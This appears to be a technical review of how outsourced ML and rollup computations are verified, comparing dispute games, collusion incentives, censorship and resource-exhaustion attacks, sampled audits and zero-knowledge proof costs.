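Two providers can save the cost of a job by agreeing on a made-up answer. Kong and colleagues' scheme rewards a provider for breaking such an agreement. Each provider commits to its answer in private. Suppose a job costs $10 to run. If the answers match, each provider receives $12. If they differ, the referee settles the dispute, the winner gets $100 and the loser gets nothing. Two providers who post the same made-up answer would each earn $12 for no work. But a provider that secretly ran the job would win the dispute and earn $90 after costs, so neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium, even if the providers can talk beforehand.

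The proof assumes that the providers can't make binding agreements. If each deposits $100 in a smart contract and forfeits it to the other for breaking their agreement, breaking it is no longer profitable. The providers must also be separate parties. A single owner of both could post one right and one wrong answer every time and collect $100 for a $10 job. To prevent this, the loser would have to forfeit a bond larger than the winner's reward.

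*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) analyses binding agreements among paid checkers. Each checker executes every batch of a rollup's transactions and computes the Merkle root of the execution trace (the record of all intermediate states). It then combines this root with its secret key to get a number that works like a lottery ticket. If the number is low enough, the checker publishes it with a proof and receives a bounty. The other checkers verify the proof and can challenge it, and a checker that loses a challenge forfeits its deposit. With ten equal checkers, each wins about a fifth of the time, so the bounty must be more than five times the cost of a check.

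If the checkers act separately, each does best by doing the work. But if a smart contract can hold them to an agreement, they can all use the same made-up root, and nobody is left to challenge it. Sheng and colleagues show that this collusion is also an equilibrium and pays the checkers more than working.

They propose to break such agreements with a bounty for the first whistleblower. In their example with ten checkers, the bounty has to be more than 120,000 times the cost of one check, mainly because they assume that resolving a dispute costs 100,000 times as much as a check. They estimate that a rollup check costs about $0.006, so the bounty would be a little over $700. The whistleblower also has to remain anonymous, since the colluders' contract could otherwise take the whistleblower's deposit. Sheng and colleagues were still designing a way to ensure anonymity.

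Checkers can also share a correct answer. One could run the job and sell the root to the others for less than it costs to compute. Sheng and colleagues find that such a market has no stable outcome in fixed strategies, because a seller whose customers include every other checker would gain more by selling them a made-up root. Anchuri and colleagues object that this doesn't cover a single operator with many accounts, which can compute the root once and use it for all of them. The proof shows only that a checker knows the root, not that it ran the job.

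Copying a correct answer does no immediate harm, but it reduces the number of independent checks. If nine of ten checkers copy from the tenth, the m in 1 − pᵐ is 1 rather than 10, even though the client pays all ten.

Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many separate operators a reward can support. Each operator pays c to run a node and d for each account it registers, and the accounts share the reward equally. If the total reward never falls as accounts join, an equilibrium with one account per operator can support at most

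1 + 2d / c

operators. When an extra account is cheap, existing operators gain more by registering another one than a newcomer would by running a node. On Arbitrum, a node costs about $1 an hour and an account about $0.91 under TRACE, a scheme in which each account has to prove that it knows the whole trace. This supports only two operators. The rollup's designers can choose the length of the trace. Making it 16 times longer would raise the limit to 29, but only by making each account spend about $14 an hour on computations that serve no other purpose.

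They also describe a reward that shrinks once there are too many accounts. Thirty accounts would share $90 an hour, which leaves each of 30 operators $1.09 after costs. But fifteen operators with two accounts each would also be in equilibrium, each making $3.18, and the contract couldn't distinguish the two cases. By the same formula, 31 accounts would share only $31, and 32 would get nothing. One attacker running a node and two accounts could therefore reduce everyone's reward to zero for about $3 an hour. The analysis doesn't cover operators who collude.

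### When checking means retraining

Conway and colleagues say that opML can treat training, like inference, as a series of state changes, but their incentive example is an answer that costs a tenth of a cent. Rollups are also a poor guide to the incentives for checking training, because a $1 check on a rollup protects up to a billion dollars, while checking a training run costs as much as the run itself.

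Suppose the company's 1,000 training steps cost $1,000 to run. With the $500 reward from the earlier example, a checker would lose money even if the provider cheated every time. To limit cheating to 2% of jobs, the reward would have to be $50,000, and the provider would need a bond at least that large for a job that earns it perhaps a few hundred dollars in profit. Rollup users also check for reasons other than the reward, but no one would do so here because nobody else needs a second copy of a model trained on one company's correspondence.

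An audit is much cheaper if the auditor reruns only one randomly chosen interval, as Gensyn suggests. Suppose the provider commits to 101 checkpoints, including the starting one, and the auditor picks one of the 100 intervals between them. If the provider stopped after step 600 and made up the rest, it saved $400 and has a 40% chance of losing its bond, so a bond of more than $600 makes this unprofitable. If it skipped only one interval, it saved $10 and has a 1% chance of losing the bond, which must then exceed $990. A bond equal to the cost of the job is therefore enough to deter a lazy provider, and the audit costs about 1% of the job plus the transfer of one 96-gigabyte checkpoint. This assumes that honest machines produce bit-identical results.

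The same audit does little against a provider that plants a backdoor. If the provider swaps the training examples in a single interval, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it. If the backdoor is worth $100,000, the bond would have to be $9.9 million to deter the provider.

The company can avoid the verifier's dilemma by paying a second provider to do the whole job, as Verde requires. This works only if the second provider computes the result independently. If it can see the first provider's hash, it can post the same one and save $1,000, so both have to commit before either hash becomes public. Even then, one provider can send the other its hash if the two are in contact. According to Anchuri and colleagues, TRACE relies on the cost of transferring the trace to make such sharing unprofitable. For training, this protection would be weak even if the second provider had to show the whole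 final checkpoint, since sending the 96-gigabyte checkpoint over a one-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes.

Each additional provider would cost another $1,000 and would have to see the company's correspondence. Letting anyone challenge the result would require publishing the data. The company will therefore probably appoint one or two checkers, and a provider that finds out who they are would need to bribe only those one or two.

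## Delay, griefing and exhaustion: can an honest challenger be outlasted?

A challenger who has rerun a job and found a false result still has to get through the dispute. The proof that it wins assumes that it can deliver every answer in time and pay for it. An attacker who cannot win the argument about the computation can attack that assumption in several ways:

- In a delay attack, the attacker keeps a dispute going even though it will lose. If the referee examines false results one after another and each takes a week, ten of them hold up the right result for ten weeks.
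- Griefing means making somebody else lose money without gaining any. A rival firm might pay $10 to dispute a correct result because the provider has to spend $100 defending it.
- In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker makes the honest party run out of something it needs. If disputing a false result takes a $100 bond and the only honest challenger has $4,000, the 41st false result becomes final.
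- Censorship means keeping the honest party's messages from the referee until its deadline has passed. On a blockchain, the attacker could pay the computers that assemble the blocks to leave out the challenger's transactions.

### Why the window lasts seven days

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an honest party needs only several hours to make all its moves in a rollup dispute if nobody interferes. Rollups allow about a week because an attacker might censor those moves. An attacker who controlled enough of the deposits that secure Ethereum could decide which blocks count, and so shut out a challenger completely. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ethereum's community widely accepts that such an attack could last no more than seven days before people agreed to continue the chain without the attacker. The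 length of the week-long window therefore depends on how fast people can organise, so faster computers would not shorten it.

If every move had its own one-week deadline, a dispute of 41 rounds with two moves each could last 82 weeks. Arbitrum's original protocol instead gave each party one clock for the whole dispute, as in chess. A party's clock runs only when it is that party's turn to move, and the party loses if its clock runs out. Each clock allows a week in case the party's moves are censored, plus a few hours to make them. A dispute can still take two weeks if a cheating party uses up its own clock and censorship uses up the honest party's.

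An attacker without such control over Ethereum can still bribe the proposers, the computers that take turns choosing the transactions in a block. Berger and colleagues model this as a game. The defender has a budget D and must get N transactions into T blocks, at most one per block. In each block, the defender offers a fee, and the attacker sees it and can match it to keep the transaction out. The attacker, with budget A, can force a win exactly when

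A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

Suppose the defender has $200 and needs to get into two of ten blocks. It offers $100 each time. To stop it, the attacker must keep it out of nine blocks, which costs $900, so an attacker with $899 fails.

For Arbitrum, a week is about 50,000 blocks, and the defender needs up to 60 moves. Berger and colleagues assume that a successful attacker could steal the $10 billion in the rollup and would spend that much on bribes. The defender then needs about $12 million, or $200,000 per move. About 2% of proposers ignore bribes and fill their blocks with the highest-paying transactions. To keep the defender out of one of those blocks, the attacker must buy almost the whole block, at about 60 times the defender's fee. Counting these proposers lowers the defender's budget to $5.6 million. It would fall below $1 million if about 20 computers could each insert transactions into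 a block, a change Ethereum's developers were considering.

Under the same formula, shortening the window from seven days to one would raise the defender's cost to about $84 million. Several disputes at once would also raise the cost. With ten, the defender would need 600 blocks and about $121 million. Berger and colleagues leave attacks of this kind to future work.

### One dispute at a time, or all at once

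For disputes settled one after another, Conway and colleagues put the longest delay in opML at T_e + (m − 1)·T_d, where T_e is the time to accept an undisputed result, T_d is the length of one dispute, and m is the number of parties, one of whom is honest. With eleven parties, the longest delay is three and a half hours if T_e is 10 minutes and T_d is 20 minutes, and 21 weeks if T_e is one week and T_d is two weeks.

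The formula treats m as fixed, but if anyone can take part, an attacker can increase it by registering more accounts (Sybils). If each account costs a $1,000 bond, the ten accounts that cause the 21-week delay cost $10,000, or about $500 per week. That may be cheap for somebody who wants to damage a competitor.

Arbitrum's original protocol was open to a version of this attack because it let each party take part in only one dispute at a time. Alvarez and colleagues describe an attacker with N accounts. One account posts a false result. The others back the correct one, and each in turn disputes the false result, plays as slowly as the rules allow, and loses on purpose. The honest party has to wait its turn, a delay of about 2N weeks. This is why Arbitrum kept its approved list until BoLD.

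Running all disputes at once removes the delay, but each honest party must defend its own claim, so five honest parties and 1,000 dishonest ones would play 5,000 games. The honest parties need the real states, while the dishonest ones can make up their hashes without running the computation.

### Claims that cover the whole computation

Both problems arise because a claim covers only the final state, so a cheater can post the right answer and lose the dispute on purpose (a false flag attack).

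Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each party commit to every state in the run. In the earlier toy example, the honest provider A computed 22, 67, 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 and 20. It now builds a Merkle tree with these eight states as leaves and posts the root, which they call a computation hash. Provider B does the same with its own numbers, 22, 67, 0, 1, 4, 14, 43 and 29. The dispute then goes down the two trees:

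1. Each provider reveals the two hashes just below its root, and the referee checks that they combine to the root. The hashes for steps 1 to 4 match, so the error is in steps 5 to 8.
2. Each provider reveals the two hashes below that one. The hashes for steps 5 and 6 differ.
3. Each provider reveals the two leaves. Both have 4 after step 5, but A has 13 after step 6 and B has 14. The referee computes step 6.

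A saboteur that posts A's root can't claim 2 instead of 1 after step 4, because the referee accepts only hashes that combine to A's root. A different tree that also ends in 20 is a separate claim, which the referee can reject without harming A. The saboteur can still post A's root and then stop responding, but the referee checks answers against the root, so A or anyone else can answer instead.

Honest parties can therefore share one claim and one bond without trusting each other. The referee can also let false claims eliminate each other.

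Hashing the state after every instruction is far too slow, so Nehab and Teixeira hash it only at intervals. They tested this on a job of 10.2 billion instructions with a hash every 16.8 million. Computing the claim took 250 seconds on one processor core, compared with 109 seconds for the job alone. One honest participant then defeated 300 dishonest ones in 128 minutes, with all of them running on one computer and no censorship.

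The drawback of sparse hashes is that parties can agree on two recorded states and still disagree about what happened between them. The dispute then needs a second level, where the parties post new claims and new bonds for the shorter stretch, and an attacker can again post many false claims.

### Four designs compared

Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT) is the first design from Cartesi, the rollup project that Nehab and Teixeira work on. It pairs claims off and eliminates half of them in each round. The honest side plays one match per round, so doubling the number of false claims adds only one match. But each round has to allow time for possible censorship. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could delay a one-level tournament by five weeks. With two levels, the delay could be 16 weeks even without censorship. With three levels and four false claims in each tournament,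 it could reach 27 weeks, and the attacker would need fewer than 80 bonds in all.

BoLD, written by researchers at Arbitrum's developer, lets all claims compete at once. The contract keeps a timer for each claim about a stretch of the run, and the timer counts only while nobody has posted a rival claim about that stretch. The contract combines these timers to decide which overall result is right. This takes at most two weeks, however many false claims there are.

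But BoLD has three levels, and every false claim at the top can force the honest side to post another bond further down. The honest side's costs therefore grow in proportion to the attacker's. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can make the attacker spend ten times as much as the defenders, who get their money back if they win. They accept that this "may create a perceived opportunity for a resource exhaustion attack".

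*Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an essay by a Cartesi contributor, calculates the bonds needed for a tenfold advantage. If the computing and fees for one challenge cost $1,000, the lowest bond has to be $10,000, the middle one $100,000 and the top one $1 million. For a hundredfold advantage, the top bond would be $1 billion.

Optimism uses ordinary state hashes and lets anyone attack any claim at any point and in as many places as they like. One saboteur's false answer can't defeat a correct claim, since anyone can counter it. But every move requires a bond, and the defender has to answer every false move. According to the essay, the attacker can use a contract to make many moves cheaply at once, and no way of setting the bonds would give the defender a clear advantage.

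Cartesi's newer design, Dave, aims to shorten the tournament without costing the defender more. The remaining claims meet in groups of up to four, in rounds of 18 hours. Censorship might make an honest party miss a deadline, so the contract doesn't eliminate a claim after its first loss. Each such loss uses up at least eight hours of the attacker's week of censorship, so the contract can safely eliminate a claim after 21 losses. Dave also matches claims with similar numbers of losses, which stops an attacker from sacrificing its weakest claims to protect the others. Each step covers many instructions, so it is practical to hash the state after every step, and the tournament needs only one level. A validity proof for the one disputed step means the contract doesn't have to run it.

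Nehab and colleagues compare the designs under an attack that costs 3 million ether. The figures for Optimism come partly from *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a forum post by the same team about a smaller attack:

| Design | Bond for a claim | Defender's outlay, as a share of the attacker's | Delay without censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRT, one level | 1 ether | under 0.001% | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ether | 15.4% | 1 week |
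| BoLD, one level (hypothetical) | 1,000 ether | 0.1% | 1 week |
| Optimism | 0.08 ether | 51% to 100% | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 ether | under 0.001% | 5 weeks |

This comparison is by the designers of two of the systems in it, and some of its figures disagree. The text gives BoLD's share as 13.4%, but it also says that an attacker with 6.5 times the defender's funds would win, which makes the share 15.4%, as in the table. The paper gives Optimism's share as 51%, while in the designers' forum post the defender matches the attacker's entire outlay. They attribute the percentages for both systems to Luca Donno of L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups, and the one for BoLD also to Offchain Labs. In his conference talk *Fraud proofs war* (2024), Donno agrees that exhaustion attacks make safety "much more complex" than the assumption of a single honest challenger suggests.

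BoLD's designers and their rival Cartesi give similar estimates of what it costs to defend BoLD. The designers say the defender needs about 10% of the attacker's outlay, and Cartesi says 13% to 15%. Against an attacker willing to lose $1 billion, the defender would have to find $100 million to $150 million within days. The estimates are even closer for a single level. Arbitrum's forum post *Fraud Proof Protocols* estimates about 1.3 ether to answer each false claim, and Cartesi's table implies 1 ether.

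They disagree more about whether the defenders could raise such a sum. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that an attacker stands to gain everything in the rollup, while a defender gains none of it. That is true of a stranger who defends the rollup for a reward, but the rollup's users would lose everything they hold in it if an attack succeeded. Together they have as much at stake as the attacker, and BoLD lets them pool their money, though it is unclear whether they would do so in time.

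Nehab and colleagues promise that Dave will reach settlement in two to five weeks, but that assumes no censorship. They calculate that an attacker with about a million accounts who used the full week of censorship could delay settlement for 50 days. They propose a variant that would nearly halve these times but have not proved a bound on its worst-case delay.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a compromise between handling all disputes at once and handling them one by one. Competing results first go through a knockout tournament, and then all the challengers dispute the surviving result in batches that can double in size. Fifteen challengers would take four rounds, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 disputes. The honest party wins part of each loser's bond and can use it in the next round, so it doesn't need more capital as the batches grow. The scheme relies on some outside limit on how many results people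 can post.

### Defending a machine learning job

The company that ordered 1,000 training steps avoids most of these attacks by choosing its two providers itself and acting as referee, so nobody can add Sybils or bribe a block proposer. A dishonest provider can still wait until just before each deadline. In Verde's game with ten checkpoints, each provider has to send five more answers after the first list of checkpoint hashes: two more lists of hashes, the list of operators, the disputed record and the operator's inputs. If the company allows a day for each, the provider can delay the result by five days.

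If anybody may challenge, the honest provider has to defend itself against people who haven't run the job. Suppose the job cost $1,000 and a challenger invents hashes that differ from the provider's starting at step 601. The provider has to rerun 111 steps, which costs $111, while the challenger spends almost nothing on computing. The challenger's bond therefore has to be more than $111, and the provider has to receive enough of it to cover the reruns.

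Ten such challengers, each disputing a different hundred steps, would force the provider to rerun 1,110 steps, more than the original job. If the provider hashes every step during a full rerun, which takes about four hours at 15 seconds a step, it can answer later questions about training steps from its records. Each additional challenger then forces it to rerun only one step, to recover the details for the operator game.

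History commitments are also more practical for training than for ordinary programs. Hashing the memory takes far longer than executing an instruction, but a training step can take seconds, so hashing after every step is practical. In Open-1B's training run, this hashing took about a fifth of the running time. Verde's hash for each step also covers the record of every operator in it. A Merkle tree over those hashes would therefore commit a provider to the whole run, down to single operators, without a second level of claims and bonds. However, the provider would have to hash every operator's output throughout the run.

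None of this works if the parties use a tolerance, as in TAO. Two honest machines get slightly different numbers and therefore different roots, so they can't share a claim. Each has to post its own bond and defend itself. History commitments need bitwise reproducibility even more than a simple dispute does.

A long window is also expensive for a provider that has to keep its checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, the company's job takes up 1.9 terabytes. A provider that finishes four such jobs a day would need 54 terabytes for the 28 jobs open during a seven-day window, and less than 8 with a one-day window.

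Most machine learning jobs are worth far less than a rollup, so they may not need a seven-day challenge window. If a false answer is worth $1,000 to the attacker and the window lasts 10 minutes, or 50 blocks, the attacker has to outbid the challenger in every block to keep a single transaction out. By Berger and colleagues' formula, the challenger needs a little over $20 to open the dispute. A full opML dispute then takes the challenger 41 moves, for which it would need about $158 with a one-hour clock or $6 with a one-day clock. These budgets protect against bribes for one answer, but an attacker who could censor Ethereum for a whole day could push through thousands of false answers at the same time.

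For very cheap jobs, the referee's fees matter more than the cost of computing. A dispute in TAO takes about 2 million gas. At the gas price that *Fraud Proof Protocols* assumes, this is 0.2 ether, or roughly $500, for an answer that may have cost a tenth of a cent to compute. A bond large enough to cover that fee would deter most honest challengers. A provider could instead post one Merkle root for a day's answers, so that one bond protects all of them. Finding the disputed answer among a million would add 20 rounds to the dispute.

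No challenge window is short enough for someone who needs an answer in seconds. A person chatting with a language model will have read the reply, and perhaps acted on it, before a challenger could finish checking it. A successful dispute can then only punish the provider or compensate the user, so the bond has to cover the harm a false answer could do. An insurer could rerun the model, vouch for the answer and pay if a dispute later overturned it, much as some people advance money to rollup users who don't want to wait. This would require one more run and, unless the insurer computed the answer alongside the provider, would delay a long answer by at least as long as the model took to write it.

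## Disputes, sampled audits or zero-knowledge proofs

Every dispute game requires the client to wait for possible challengers and show them the job. A validity proof, which the provider sends with the result, can avoid both. In 2024, Conway and colleagues described opML as needing few resources and suitable for models of any size, and validity proofs as extremely resource-intensive and limited to small models. They reported that a proof for a language model with 1 million parameters took about 80 minutes. They put the proof's computation and memory at more than 1,000 times those of the job. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated at least 10,000 times the computation. For inference, both overhead estimates are now out of date.

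A proof can be quick to check because testing a result is often easier than computing it. Suppose a provider claims that Y is the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, W and X. Computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. A client that has all three matrices can pick a random vector r and compare Y·r with W·(X·r), which takes about 50 million. If Y is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses this test, which goes back to Freivalds (1977), as a quick diagnostic.

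A validity proof is more complicated because the client has neither the weights nor the intermediate results. The provider commits to all these numbers, and the client checks equations between them at random points. For functions such as softmax, the provider shows that its values appear in a public table. Most of the computation is cryptographic work that the provider must do for every elementary step.

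Sampled audits and trusted hardware are options between disputes and zero-knowledge proofs. In a sampled audit, the provider commits to the whole job and then proves or reveals a few randomly chosen pieces. Trusted hardware signs a statement of what it ran.

| | Dispute game | Validity proof | Sampled audit | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | One honest party reruns the job and reaches the referee in time | Sound cryptography, a correct translation of the model into equations and, in some systems, an honest setup | The provider can't predict the sample, and the penalty deters it | An honest chip maker and an unbroken seal |
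| Who pays | The client, for a second run, or challengers hoping for a reward | The provider, for every job | The provider for commitments, the provider or auditor for the sampled pieces | The provider, for a slightly slower run |
| When the result is final | After the challenge window, or when two chosen providers agree | When the proof checks out | When the sampled pieces check out | At once |
| Who sees the data | Every challenger, and the referee in part | Only the provider, if the proof is zero-knowledge | The auditor, at least in part | Nobody outside the chip |
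| Which arithmetic it checks | Floating-point with reproducible kernels, or fixed-point | Usually fixed-point | Either | Whatever the chip runs |

### What a proof costs now

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the time needed to prove a model's computation with the time needed to run it normally on the same machine. With zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, and a 7-billion-parameter model, a proof for 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds on a GPU, 341 times as long as running the model in PyTorch. A proof for 2,048 tokens took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long. Each figure comes from only one or two runs and excludes a one-off setup.

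Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's original result on an A100, although part of the gain comes from Sable's GPU, which has 3.5 times as many cores. The same comparison lists FlashProve at 0.56 trillionths on an H100, but this figure counts only the weights its model uses for each token, which are a subset of the total.

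Published times for smaller models vary widely. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed DeepProve, another proof system, on an ordinary processor, and Lim and Yong used a modified version of DeepProve.

| System | Model and length | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 16-core processor | 21.8 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 526 s |
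| DeepProve, modified by Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters, 8 tokens | Two 64-core processors | 1,256 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | GPU | 47.8 s |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, per 1,000 tokens | GPU with 3.5 times the A100's cores | 15 to 24 s, from the rates above |

Generating a zero-knowledge proof once took thousands of times as long as running the model. That has fallen to a few hundred times and may now be below a hundred. In the zkLLM test, the ordinary run took about 0.013 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, so the rates for Sable and FlashProve would be 35 to 55 times that. This estimate is rough because a faster GPU would also speed up the ordinary run.

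Some other figures are harder to use. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer separately, gives a proving time of about two minutes for a GPT-2-sized model, but this is a projection for 12 GPUs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses a 2025 paper that reports 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model without describing the experiment. It also notes that Attestable, which announced proofs for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, has not named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its security claims.

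Proofs of training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system from 2024 that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 44.7 seconds for VeriLoRA, which proves LoRA fine-tuning, on a 13-billion-parameter model with only 64 tokens. A batch of eight texts of 2,048 tokens each has 256 times as many tokens, so at the same rate per token, proving 1,000 such steps would take 132 days, although longer inputs usually take less time per token.

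### When a proof is cheaper than a second run

Suppose a job takes C units of compute to run and generating a proof takes k times as much. Running the job once and proving it takes (1 + k)·C. Running it twice takes 2C, plus the compute for a dispute multiplied by the probability of one.

The company's 1,000 training steps cost $1,000. If one job in a hundred ends in a dispute, and both providers then rerun 11.1% of the job, disputes add $2.22 on average. Two runs with disputes therefore cost $2,002. One run plus a proof costs:

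| Proving overhead k | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $11,000 |
| 50 | $51,000 |
| 300 | $301,000 |
| 10,000 | About $10 million |

Running a job once and proving the result is cheaper than running it twice only if the proof costs less than one run. If reproducible kernels slow both runs by 67%, the two runs cost $3,344 and the break-even cost of a proof rises to 2.3 times that of one ordinary run. Even the lowest estimate for proving inference is about 15 times that break-even cost.

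Proofs compare better when many people need to rely on the result, because producing a proof takes the same computation however many people check it. If n people each rerun the job because they trust nobody else, the total computation is (1 + n)·C, so at an overhead of 300 a proof takes less computation for more than 300 such people. A popular blockchain application might have that many users, but the company's private model does not. A proof also avoids the verifier's dilemma, since checking it takes almost no computation.

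A proof isn't always faster. Conway and colleagues point out that for a large model, proving can take longer than the challenge window.

### Secrecy

In a dispute, challengers see the weights and the input. The parties may also reveal activations (the intermediate results inside the network), and the referee needs the inputs of the disputed step. If the referee is a smart contract, everyone can see those inputs. A challenger must already have the prompt, because it can detect a false answer only by running the model on it. Disputes therefore don't hide the prompt from challengers, although Chan and colleagues argue that a dispute protects the prompt because it usually exposes only some activations.

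A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so a provider could keep its model secret and still prove that every answer came from the same weights. The customer would need someone it trusts to confirm which model those weights belong to, because a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong). The provider still sees the prompt, because it has to run the model on it. Many validity proofs, including those from Sable and from Lim and Yong's prototype, are not zero-knowledge and may leak information about the weights.

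Liang and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to test a finished model without revealing it. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and the proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The proof shows only how well the model scores, so the company's model might pass after 600 training steps as easily as after 1,000, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless a test text contained the trigger.

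Conway and colleagues suggest combining the methods by proving the first layers in zero knowledge and leaving the rest to disputes. Challengers would then see activations instead of the prompt. Conway and colleagues claim that nobody could recover the prompt from the activations, but they offer no proof or test.

### Which arithmetic a proof covers

Most proofs cover a fixed-point copy of the model, which may behave differently from the original. Lim and Yong's first copy of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it kept only 12 bits for the numbers passed between layers. With about 24 bits, its most likely next token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of 334,705 positions, so a customer who ordered the floating-point model could get a valid proof for a noticeably different one.

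Zero-knowledge proofs can also allow a tolerance. Lim and Yong's checks on normalization layers accept a range of values, and Lim and Yong have not shown that every value in the range leads to the same text. Sable's proofs fix how every value is rounded. A dispute game with reproducible kernels covers the floating-point arithmetic that the provider actually ran.

### Committing first, sampling afterwards

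A provider that knew which pieces the auditor would check could compute only those. It therefore has to commit to all M pieces before the auditor draws s of them at random. If b pieces are false, the chance of drawing at least one is

p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces from M. With ten pieces, two of them false, and three samples, this is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If only one piece is false, the chance is simply s/M, so the auditor would have to check 90% of the pieces to have a 90% chance of finding it.

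Lim and Yong divide a language model into chunks, about two per layer, and commit to the activations at every boundary. They always prove the first and last chunks, which tie the proof to the prompt and the answer, and they prove a sample of the rest. For TinyLlama, proving five sampled chunks and the two ends took 277 seconds, 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. The chance of catching a single false chunk among the other 45 was 11%.

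They also ran the method on Llama 2 70B. The proof covered three sampled chunks out of 161, plus the two ends, and took 21 minutes. A single false chunk would have a 1.9% chance of being sampled, so a provider that repeated the same fraud would have about a 50% chance of being caught only after 37 separate audits. The model could process at most eight tokens. Running its integer version took 97.4% of the total time, which implies more than 13 hours.

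Proving time depends mostly on the number of weights, so combining requests into one proof saves time. One proof for twelve requests took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. But the twelve requests share one sample, so a provider that cheats on all of them has one chance of being caught instead of twelve.

The random numbers that choose the sample must come from outside, after the provider has committed, and each request must allow only one commitment. If the sample depends only on the provider's commitments, a cheating provider can change a commitment and try again until the sample misses the false piece. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. With the 70-billion-parameter settings, the first attempt would succeed about 98% of the time.

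*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning but replays the sampled steps instead of proving them. The provider hashes a record of every step and regularly saves the full training state as a checkpoint. After the random draw, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the training through the sampled step. With 10 samples from 200 steps, the chance of drawing at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten.

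To improve these odds, Xia and colleagues take more samples from steps with unusual changes in the loss (the model's measured error) or unusually large or small weight updates. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, audits took 49% and 67% less time than with uniform sampling for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, but 38% more time for skipped updates that didn't look unusual. These savings are optimistic because they set the sample sizes knowing which steps were false. A real auditor wouldn't know this, and the provider could report smoother numbers.

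Uniform sampling, like the single-interval audit Gensyn suggests, catches lazy providers more easily than planted backdoors. If the company's provider made up the last 400 of 1,000 steps, five samples would have a 92% chance of including a false one. If the provider instead swapped the data in only five steps, the auditor would need 369 samples for a 90% chance of finding one of them. The auditor also sees the weights and the training data.

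*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces cryptographic proofs of the arithmetic with checks along a random path through the network. The provider commits to the activation of every neuron in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random output neuron and checks its value against the published weights and the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons worked badly because two different models often diverge only in late layers.

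The method of Anchuri and colleagues takes the provider milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. The guarantee is weaker, since the formal argument covers only a provider that swaps in a model with substantially different behaviour. Anchuri and colleagues tested other kinds of cheating by trying to forge activations, both by gradient descent and by working backwards from a false output, and every forgery failed. The opened values also reveal parts of the model. Baser and colleagues check only the layers they judge most important and report even less overhead relative to the job, 0.97% for the provider of a LLaMA 2 model. Their guarantee is also statistical.

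### Zero-knowledge proofs inside a dispute

Dave ends a dispute with a proof, as Conway and colleagues propose for opML. If Verde did the same, the referee would no longer need to download or run the disputed operator. If a training step had 10,000 operators that each took the same compute, and proving one took 300 times as much compute as running it, the proof would take 3% as much compute as the step. The proof would also hide the operator's inputs from the referee, but it would have to reproduce the floating-point rounding exactly.

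Kailua and OP Succinct Lite, two systems for optimistic rollups, settle disputes without rounds of interaction. The provider posts the state after each of many intervals, and a challenger defeats the whole claim by proving that one of these states is false. Supporters of these one-shot fraud proofs say that the loser's bond pays for the proof, that challengers need little money or hardware, and that withdrawals could take only hours.

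Teixeira, who helped design Dave, and a co-author dispute all three claims. They agree that one honest challenger can keep false results out, but argue that it can't prevent delays. Every false claim needs its own proof, so an attacker with thousands of accounts can force the challenger to prove nearly every interval. Their example is BOB, a rollup that posts a result every 12 hours, divided into 3,600 intervals. They estimate that proofs cost $0.33 per block, so the challenger would need about $100,000 for a week of proofs. If it had only a hundredth of the necessary hardware, the rollup would run at a hundredth of its speed. They also argue that the window must stay at about a week because of censorship.

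As in other schemes that pay the whole bond to the challenger, the attacker can challenge itself and get its money back. If it submits its proof just before the honest challenger's, the challenger has paid for a proof and gets nothing. The most effective remedy that Teixeira and his co-author found is to burn half the bond, so that the attacker loses

bond / (2 × cost of a proof)

for every dollar the challenger spends.

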